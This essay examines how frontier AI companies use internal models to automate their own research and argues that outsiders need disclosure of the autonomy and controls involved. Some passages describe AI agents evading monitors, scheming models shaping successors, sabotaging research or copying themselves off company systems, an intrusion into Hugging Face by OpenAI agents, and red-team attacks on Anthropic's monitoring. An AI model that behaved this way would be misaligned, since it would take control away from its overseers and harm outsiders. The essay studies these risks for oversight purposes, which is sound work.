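# Transparency into automated AI research: why outsiders may need to know how much autonomy companies give their internal models

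## How AI companies use their own models to build the next ones

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Most of it happens inside frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, gathered experts on the subject. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, leading companies had already started using their own systems to speed up their research, so that each generation helped build the next.

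Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but only a company's staff and the people they invite can examine the models it uses internally to help build new ones. Some researchers argue that the public, independent assessors and governments nonetheless have a strong interest in what those internal models do.

### The steps in making a model

Work on a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts with an idea, such as a new way to arrange or train the network. Engineers turn the idea into code and try it on small, cheap models. If it helps, the company adds it to the plan for a large one. The company then assembles training data and uses a great deal of computing power for the main training run (pre-training), in which the model learns to predict the data, and for further training that shapes how the model answers and acts. Staff measure what the resulting model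 can do, test whether it is safe, and decide who may use it. The steps overlap, and a company repeats the early ones many times for each model it releases.

The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, describes broadly how people and AI agents divide research work. AI agents are models that take actions on a computer as well as producing text. They write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, while agents do a growing share of the rest.

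AI models seem to be weak at coming up with original research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to find an improvement as good as a training technique that human researchers had recently published. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper, and their best attempts reached 15% of the technique's performance gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The test covered only one technique, but the result is consistent with people still choosing the direction of research.

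Coding is the oldest way companies use their models to build new ones. Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used the last generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024.

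AI systems have since begun to run experiments too. According to an OpenAI employee cited in the Axios article *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them. OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which it describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both accounts come from inside the company, and in both, people still set the tasks.

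Models also make training data. OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 that the model foreshadowed a loop in which the previous model helps generate training data for the next, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. This shapes the new model more directly than help with coding does, because the new model learns from the old one's output. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite research on how language models pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. They want companies to say which models influence the development of later ones, so that outsiders can trace where a trait came from.

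AI systems help oversee training runs and can also work on the training methods. OpenAI has written that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it announced in May 2025, to improve algorithms, including those used to train the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

Developers also use internal models for evaluation, safety testing and research on alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend, according to Charnock and colleagues. Delegating testing is more awkward than delegating ordinary coding, because a fault in a model that helps test its successor could hide a fault in the successor. People still decide whether a model is fit for use, but they may be relying on evidence that another model helped produce.

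### The feedback loop and its limiting case

These steps can form a loop, because more capable AI can do more of the research, and the research can produce more capable AI. If a model halves the time that engineers need to set up an experiment, they can run more experiments, find improvements sooner, and train a better model, which can then take over some of the work of reading the results as well. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, stresses that AI works much faster than people, so the process should speed up as AI does more of it.

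Automated AI research will not necessarily keep speeding up. A large experiment occupies its chips for days no matter how quickly an agent wrote the code, and a person who must approve each result can approve only so many. The AI Security Institute says the extent and speed of future automation are uncertain, and it sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

In its strictest sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. ABC News reported that some leading companies use the phrase for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. The difference matters when an executive says that recursive self-improvement is near, because in the loose sense it has been going on for years, as Thickstun says, while in the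 strict sense it has not happened. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, which falls between the two senses because the company also said that people supervise the work.

The best direct evidence on the strict sense is recent. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, presented a set of 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, which about 60 AI researchers had contributed for the company Scale AI. The tasks range from choosing training data and designing model architectures to building better evaluators. Each one starts the agent off with a working baseline and has a best possible score. The agent's mark is the share of the distance between the two that it covers on a hidden test:

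share of gap closed = (agent's score − baseline) ÷ (best possible score − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed (74 − 11) ÷ (100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap. Averaged over all the tasks, the strongest of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived.

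That conclusion looks right, but the percentages do not mean that an agent does 30% of a researcher's job. Where the best possible score is zero loss (no prediction error), even an excellent human researcher would close only part of the gap, because ordinary text can't be predicted perfectly. This may partly explain the low pre-training figure. The leading models on the list are also ones available to customers, and a company may have a stronger one that it hasn't released.

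The companies disagree about where automating AI research should lead. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI "researcher" by March 2028. It has also said that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". In March 2026, Elon Musk said of his company xAI's Grok models that humans were gradually getting "less and less in the loop". If the choices are to be democratic and informed, people outside these companies need some way to know how far the automation has gone.

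### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the term still applies once the public can use the model too.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early and influential study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defined internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues drew on the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the field, though the passage they quote mentions only "use by the system's developer". The emphasis on exclusive use fits their concern, because they expected companies to keep more and more of their best systems to themselves, where nobody outside could judge what the systems were doing or how risky they were.

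Charnock and colleagues consider a model internally deployed if the company uses it for privileged tasks, whether or not customers can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's AI research, development work or operational infrastructure. The tasks they list are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure.

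OpenAI sells Codex to the public, so Codex's work on OpenAI's own training runs falls outside a definition of internal deployment that requires exclusive internal use. Yet an agent that monitors and debugs a training run is closely involved in building the next model. Under the same definition, a model that had spent months writing training code would stop being internally deployed on the day the company put it on sale, even if it kept doing the same work with the same permissions.

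Outsiders also can't learn much from the public product about the version a company uses internally. Stix and colleagues note that an internal system may have different safeguards and permissions from its external counterpart, and that staff or other AI systems may get special access to it for high-value purposes such as automating research. For example, a customer who asks Codex to fix a web page doesn't learn what Codex is allowed to do in OpenAI's training cluster.

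The privileged-task definition also has a gap, though a smaller one. It would exclude a powerful unreleased model that staff used only for drafting contracts. Charnock and colleagues answer that a company with such a model is very likely to use it for privileged tasks as well, which seems right. They also grant that secrecy brings a separate problem, because outsiders find it especially hard to assess the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models, and so to estimate how much damage a thief could do with one. They prefer the term "unreleased models" here. The distinction is useful because internal deployment concerns what a model does inside its company, whether or not the model is also for sale, while release concerns who else can use it.

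### Why outsiders hear late

A model becomes useful to the company developing it before it is ready for customers. Anthropic has said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The company set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use. Employees can work with a model while the company prepares for a public launch, which also requires a product that works at scale, safeguards against misuse by millions of people, documentation and pricing.

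Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models internal. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A model that can do some of their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market, particularly if a leading company can use it to extend its lead. Announcing the model early would also help rivals, since news of a large training run well before release is commercially sensitive. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues thought companies would likely use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems were in use. Companies have continued to release models publicly since then, but the incentive they described remains.

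A model can work inside a company for weeks or months before outsiders know it exists, partly because of how developers report on their models. They tell the public about a model mainly in a system card, a document on its abilities and safety tests that usually comes out with the release. Work that isn't tied to a particular release, such as continuing research or the evaluation of other models, can therefore go unreported. An internal model may also have no launch date, because the company keeps training it, connecting it to more tools and putting it back to work, with no obvious moment for an announcement.

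The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) places some of the risks "during AI development itself", the period outsiders know least about. The delay therefore matters more than it would if the risks began at release.

Outsiders would need to know three things about a company's internal models. The first is how much autonomy the company grants them, meaning how much they may do without a person directing, approving or reviewing it, as distinct from what they are able to do. The second is what controls the company has in place to prevent incidents, such as restricted permissions, monitoring, logging and human review. Charnock and colleagues claim that the public, third parties and governments have a strong interest in knowing both. The third is who holds the power that comes with such models, and whether anyone outside a small group in one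 organisation can check how that power is used. On this last point, Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose roughly how many employees have access to the internal models and how senior those employees are.

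## What it means to give a model autonomy in research

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges and leads 26% of its AI research and development. OpenAI reports that its systems can do research tasks that would take a person days. These figures are the best-known public evidence of AI research automation, but none directly measures granted autonomy, meaning what the companies let their models do unsupervised.

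### Ability, share of work and permission

A model's ability is what it can do when someone gives it a task. Its share of the work is how much of a company's research and engineering it carries out. Its granted autonomy is what the company permits it to do, which can differ widely from both. A model may have the skill to launch a large training run but no access to the computing cluster. It may write nearly all of a company's code while a person approves each change. A company may also let a model change things it isn't good at changing, which is probably the most dangerous combination.

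The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks by this measure. In everyday use, people let models run for much shorter stretches. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent Claude Code, found that the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

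METR's figure measures a person's working time, while the study's measures Claude's running time. The growth in session length is more informative than the gap between the two figures. Session length rose smoothly across releases, but it should have jumped with each new model if ability were the only limit. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise. The study covers Claude Code users in general, so it doesn't show how much autonomy Anthropic's own researchers allow.

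Even full automation, on one careful definition, is a measure of what AI can do, not of how much autonomy it is given. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) imagines the leading AI company firing all its technical staff. If its technical progress then slowed by less than 25%, AI research would be fully automated. Cotra admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and draws a comparison with farming, where machines do much of the work but output would fall to zero if people did none. AI could likewise do a large share of research while progress still depended entirely on people. A company could also pass Cotra's test and still require a person to approve every training run, or fall far short of it and leave its agents unattended.

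### The parts of granted autonomy

Permission is easier to measure in parts: how long a model works without human steering, which systems it may change, what share of its changes an expert reviews, who sets the goal, and who can stop it.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported in September 2026 that, according to data OpenAI published, more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Interventions are an imperfect guide to what an agent is allowed to do, because a researcher may step in when the agent is simply stuck as well as when the company requires a check.

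How much damage a model's mistakes can do depends partly on which systems it may change. An agent that can edit only its own copy of some experimental code can do little damage, but one that can edit the training pipeline, the software that prepares data and trains models, can alter the next model. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Such work would normally take two to three days. The same access would also have let a bad change affect many jobs. We can't tell from one anecdote how often Anthropic's engineers grant such access.

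Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff and models produce more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated reviewer is a real improvement, but a count of reviewed changes needs to distinguish human review from model review.

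Goals vary in scope. Anthropic's examples range from fixing an export button, to finding out why a network slows under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. The company says that in engineering work, people still set the goal but no longer need to specify the method.

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 had the same division of labour. Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0% matched the weak supervisor's performance and 100% matched that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale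 models.

Goals and methods are hard to separate, because a long project contains many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude judge, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because Anthropic selected both sets of moments, the test doesn't show whether people or models choose better overall. But researchers could gradually hand this kind of decision over to models without anyone at the company deciding that models should set the direction.

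Companies can also stop a model at more than one level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy the company's systems. Stopping an agent halfway through a task requires a faster mechanism. Anthropic has a monitor that checks agents' actions before they run, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Users can also stop an agent themselves. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve more of its actions automatically but also interrupt it more often. They have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong, which works well when a mistake can be undone but badly when an agent deletes a dataset that has no copy.

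### Anthropic's 80%: lines of code

Anthropic says that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes depends heavily on what one counts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%" across the company. Anthropic's leaders have also publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines that engineers merged into production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the merged code, and possibly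 much less.

A line count gives the same weight to a line that sets how fast a model learns as to a line in an internal dashboard. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out on its blog in October 2025 that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code, so a high share does not necessarily mean a similarly large gain in productivity. The codebase also includes Anthropic's products, so the 80% describes the company's software in general more than its research. Most importantly, the figure leaves out nearly everything about what the model was permitted to do. An engineer might have specified a change in detail and read every line of the result, or might have typed one sentence and merged whatever came back, and the code would count toward the 80% either way.

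### Anthropic's 26%: tasks that Claude leads

The 26% figure comes closer to measuring granted autonomy. Anthropic published it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on agent oversight and computing use. Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* had proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks.

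The scale has six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. In between, AI goes from assisting to collaborating to leading. At AL4, where it leads, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

To produce the number, according to IT之家, Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 model development tasks. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above, and none reached AL5.

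In February 2026, the share that Claude led had been below 1%. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from an AI governance research organisation, gives the comparison as "just 1% five months earlier" and describes the 26% as work done "with only high-level supervision". The five months may be counted back from July, the month of the sampled records, rather than from August.

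Part of the jump could come from the way the index works. Suppose a company has 100 equally weighted kinds of task, and in 25 of them people give the model one or two instructions along the way. If a better model makes those instructions unnecessary, the index rises by 25 percentage points, even though people have given up only a little of the work in each of those tasks. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was already at collaboration or above, so many tasks may have been just below the threshold. For the same reason, the share at the next level, AL5, could stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

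The method also relies on Claude to judge how much Claude does, and models may not judge this reliably. Owen and Bye found that agents fell far short of a human-designed training technique, and they subtitled their article on whether AI can automate AI research "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Written records are also biased, because a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea may leave no trace in Slack.

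Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it wouldn't show how closely people supervise Claude or which tasks it leads. "Supervise" could mean that a researcher checks every result or that someone skims a summary at the end of the day. And a model that leads the clean-up of old test scripts has less autonomy than one that leads changes to the data that shape the next model's behaviour.

### OpenAI's research tasks that take days

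GovAI's paper also says that OpenAI reported systems "routinely completing R&D tasks that would take days for staff". OpenAI itself says only that its "research intern" can do such tasks when they are "well-defined" and a person directs the work, not how often it does them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is one of the paper's many authors, so the stronger wording may reflect what people inside the company see, but the published figures support the weaker wording.

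If more than half of the successful half-day tasks needed a person to step in, tasks lasting several days probably needed at least as much help. The six-month average may understate what the newest agents could do in September, but the later figures are also mixed. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

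"Well-defined" is an important limit too, because someone has to define the task, and in research that can be the harder part. OpenAI's measure is also based on how long a task would take a person, and an agent might finish a three-day task in an hour. An outsider can't infer from it that agents at OpenAI run for days with nobody watching.

Averages also hide differences between people. A few OpenAI researchers seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly, according to a September report in Fortune (2026). If a few staff delegate most of their work, the company may have given its models a lot of autonomy in one part of its research while its typical researcher still checks everything.

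### Hard cases

Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at one company, and people review all of it. At a second company, AI writes only 30%, but it can change the training pipeline without anyone reviewing the changes. The first company is three times as automated by share of code, but the second has given its AI more autonomy where it matters most. If the AI made a faulty change to the filter that selects training data, a reviewer at the first company could catch it. At the second, the change would go straight into the next model, and staff might not notice until the finished model behaved oddly.

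The first company isn't necessarily safe. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had to review eight times as much code in the same number of hours, they could spend only an eighth as long on each line. The second company might have restricted its agents, for instance by letting them change only a pipeline for small experiments that produce models it never uses. Outsiders would need to know which systems are involved and how good the review is before they could tell which company is safer.

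If a person approves every change without understanding it, the company on paper reviews 100% of its models' work and grants them almost no autonomy, but in practice the model decides. Approval limits a model only if the reviewer would refuse a bad change. Some Anthropic staff already describe losing track of their work. One employee wrote in an internal discussion that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one person's remark, but it describes a plausible result of delegating work faster than one can follow it.

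If a model made a change and the only person in the approval chain can't follow it, the change should be counted as unreviewed. Managers have always signed off on work they don't fully understand, but a director who approves a bridge design without being able to check the calculations relies on engineers who can, and who answer for the result. When a model did the work, there may be no such engineer, and then nobody understands what was approved. A company could identify these changes, however, only by testing what its staff understand.

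Models that supervise other models are harder to classify. Anthropic says that its agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. If one agent directs ten others for a night, each of the ten gets regular instructions from the first agent, but the group works all night without human direction. Granted autonomy concerns direction by people, so the whole night is the right length of time to count.

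Anthropic's monitoring after the fact has a similar structure. Its automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to people, IT之家 reports. People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. At this volume there may be no alternative, and an automated check is much better than none. But the monitor has an important permission of its own, because it determines which transcripts people see. If it misses the same kinds of mistakes as the agents it watches, those mistakes could get past both. A fair count would separate work that a competent person reviewed, work that only a model reviewed, and work that neither reviewed.

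### Where routine development ends

Krystal Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2026), Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Jackson thus treats the set-up around a model as part of the problem, which makes sense because the same model can fix a bug for an engineer or run unattended on the training pipeline, and only the second use comes anywhere near recursive self-improvement.

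The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports that developers and researchers broadly agree that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but haven't agreed on what it should look like.

Anthropic has described the threshold in two ways, one based on ability and the other on permission. *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The permission-based threshold would be more useful to outsiders, because a company can decide how much oversight to keep but may discover only afterwards what its models were able to do.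 However, Kaplan's wording doesn't specify what counts as oversight. Approval by a person who doesn't understand the changes might qualify, and so might a monitor that passes 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers.

Looking at the separate parts of granted autonomy makes it easier to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement. It is routine development when an agent spends an afternoon on a task a researcher chose, works in a copy of the code that can't affect anything else, and has its work read by an expert. A system that picks its own research goals, edits the training pipeline and starts the next training run on another model's approval is close to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, even if someone could still switch it off. Most real arrangements will fall in between, and a company can move from the first kind to the second one task at a time. A safeguard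 that takes effect when a model is allowed to change the training pipeline without expert review would catch this shift earlier than one tied to the share of code that AI writes.

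## The argument for telling outsiders, premise by premise

A safeguard that depends on what a model may change works only if someone notices when the permission changes. Usually only the company that grants the permission can notice. The case for telling outsiders rests on six premises:

1. A company's choices about its internal models can seriously harm people outside the company before it releases anything.
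2. The size of the danger depends on how much autonomy the models have, what controls the company applies and who is in command.
3. Outsiders can't learn these facts from released products.
4. Developers left to themselves will disclose too little.
5. Outsiders who had the facts would make better decisions.
6. The cost of disclosure is acceptable.

If all six premises hold, outsiders have a strong interest in the information. That interest could be met without making everything public, since a regulator could read a full account of a company's controls while the public reads a summary. A law is one way to get the information, but companies can also publish it voluntarily or let assessors in by contract. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for transparency.

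### Where the argument comes from

Much of the reasoning appears in METR's short January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, many companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before its release. METR thought this approach suited cars, toys and medical devices, because those products mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. All of this could happen before the company tests the model just ahead of release.

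Theft is the hardest of these dangers to remove. If a company withdraws a product or stops its staff from using a model, the dangers of that use end. But someone could still steal the trained model's files, even if the company never runs it again. METR pointed out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must meet strict security requirements long before anyone deploys the results.

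METR gave two reasons for telling the public. One was that a company that imposes risks on people owes them, in fairness, an account of its precautions, which independent experts should scrutinise. The other was that people can prepare for what they know about. For example, if we know that a company's model can produce a photorealistic image of any scene, we can be more suspicious of images. METR did not ask companies to share everything. It compared them to security researchers, who can disclose a software flaw responsibly without announcing it the moment they find it.

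In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published three months later, Stix and colleagues gave further reasons why internal use could be riskier than public use. A company has commercial and reputational reasons to make its products safe, but these are weaker for a tool that only employees see. Safeguards can also make a model less useful, so companies may face pressure to weaken them internally. Companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with even harmful requests. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of their account was speculative because little information about internal use was public.

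They focused on two dangers. A model that covertly pursues its own goals, which they call a scheming model, could shape its successors while it does research. And a company, or a few people inside it, could build up economic and political power without anyone outside detecting it. They propose a narrower audience for disclosure than METR does. Selected people, such as cleared employees and the relevant government agencies, would learn what the internal systems can do, how they performed in evaluations and what safety measures apply.

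The arguments in both papers rested mainly on what could happen. Evidence for the first premise, that internal choices can harm outsiders, has since come from incidents such as the several-day intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents that METR later investigated. Tests of companies' controls support the second premise, that the danger depends on how a company runs its models, because the same model is more dangerous if it can evade its monitor. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

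### Why rules written for products miss internal use

If regulators already saw what happens inside AI companies, outsiders would have less need to ask for more information. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined four sets of rules: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and a federal bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. They found three gaps and traced them to assumptions from product regulation: that a company develops a product before deploying it, that the risks come from external use, and that duties begin when the product reaches the market.

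The first gap is unclear scope. The Senate bill would forbid companies to deploy systems that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. A company could use a very capable system internally for years without breaking that ban. The California and New York laws do cover internal use, but both require a review of risk assessments before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, and neither defines the word. It is unclear whether it would cover ten researchers who use a model all day, or a thousand who use it once a week.

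The second is one-off compliance. A regulator can assess a product at launch because the product stays much the same until the next version. An internal model has no customers who need it to stay the same, so it can change all the time. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March its abilities could be very different, but the company may not have had to report anything, because each change was small and the company decides which changes are substantial. The state laws also require quarterly summaries, which would eventually let regulators check again, though without the underlying test data.

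The third is information asymmetry: the company knows far more than the regulator. When a product is on the market, officials can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and rival companies even if its maker tells them nothing. Internal use produces far less of this information. The Senate bill would let the government demand code, training data and a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but officials would first have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because regulators need information to establish that a system falls under the law but can't compel a company to provide it until they have done so. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register, but registration doesn't reveal which systems a developer runs internally.

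The information gap matters most to the argument. Even if legislators defined "extensive" use or required monthly reports, regulators would still depend on the company's own description of its systems. Kwon and Casper add that the public should care about internal systems even if every released product is safe, because those systems influence which products come next and how soon.

### What outsiders can work out for themselves

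Kwon and Casper slightly overstate their case when they write that internal deployment generates no external signals. Companies buy chips, hire people and release models, and their staff sometimes talk. Outsiders have used these clues, with mixed results.

Revenue is one example. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a 2026 essay, the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. The combined rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and so was becoming a larger part of the total.

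Purchases of computing power can mislead in the other direction. More computing usually means better models, so an outsider might expect a company's progress to speed up only when its training runs grow faster. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026). An outsider relying on chip orders could have missed the speedup.

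Hiring is ambiguous evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but METR judged that AI probably accounted for most of it by October. Job advertisements couldn't have settled the question, because a company might hire more researchers if AI makes each of them more productive, or fewer if AI does their work.

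Outsiders can also test released models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did this for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Such tests show what a model can do, but outsiders can run them only after its release, which can be long after the company first had it. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it public. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could instead use the date a model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

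Even when a company publishes a figure, outsiders may not be able to interpret it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code how much more productive its researchers had become. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and that each piece of code still needs as much planning and checking as before. Even if coding became instant, output could only double. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be wrong if output rose eightfold, but the figure alone doesn't show which. Planning and checking may have become faster too, or engineers may be doing less of both.

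Leaks can reveal what purchase records would not, but outsiders can't count on them to arrive in time. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT". A journalist reported this remark in 2023, too late to help anyone prepare for ChatGPT.

Together, these signals can suggest that a company is speeding up. But outsiders can't tell from them whether a person must approve changes to the training pipeline, whether the monitoring works, or which executives can use the strongest model without anyone checking. The third premise is about these facts and holds for them.

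### What companies volunteered in 2026

In 2025 there was good reason to expect that developers would disclose too little. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that companies were barely meeting their existing transparency commitments, and quoted a complaint that they both do the homework and grade it.

Their record in 2026 is better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about the risk of agents causing harm within the companies. OpenAI let two outside researchers attack its internal monitoring for three weeks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A company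 determined to hide its internal work would be unlikely to give outsiders this much access.

This access also produced the best evidence that voluntary disclosure falls short. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR concluded that the public report overall understated the acceleration. Each statement in the public version was defensible, but a reader would have come away more confident than Anthropic was that the factor was below two.

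METR had other disagreements with Anthropic's reports. In May, it found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review came nearly four months after 15 July, a long time in a field where companies may release several models a year.

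Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish these criticisms. Without its cooperation, outsiders would not know that the public and private reports differed, and they would miss a similar difference at a company that gave no such access. Elon Musk says people are less and less in the loop at xAI, which was not among the four companies that let METR test their internal models.

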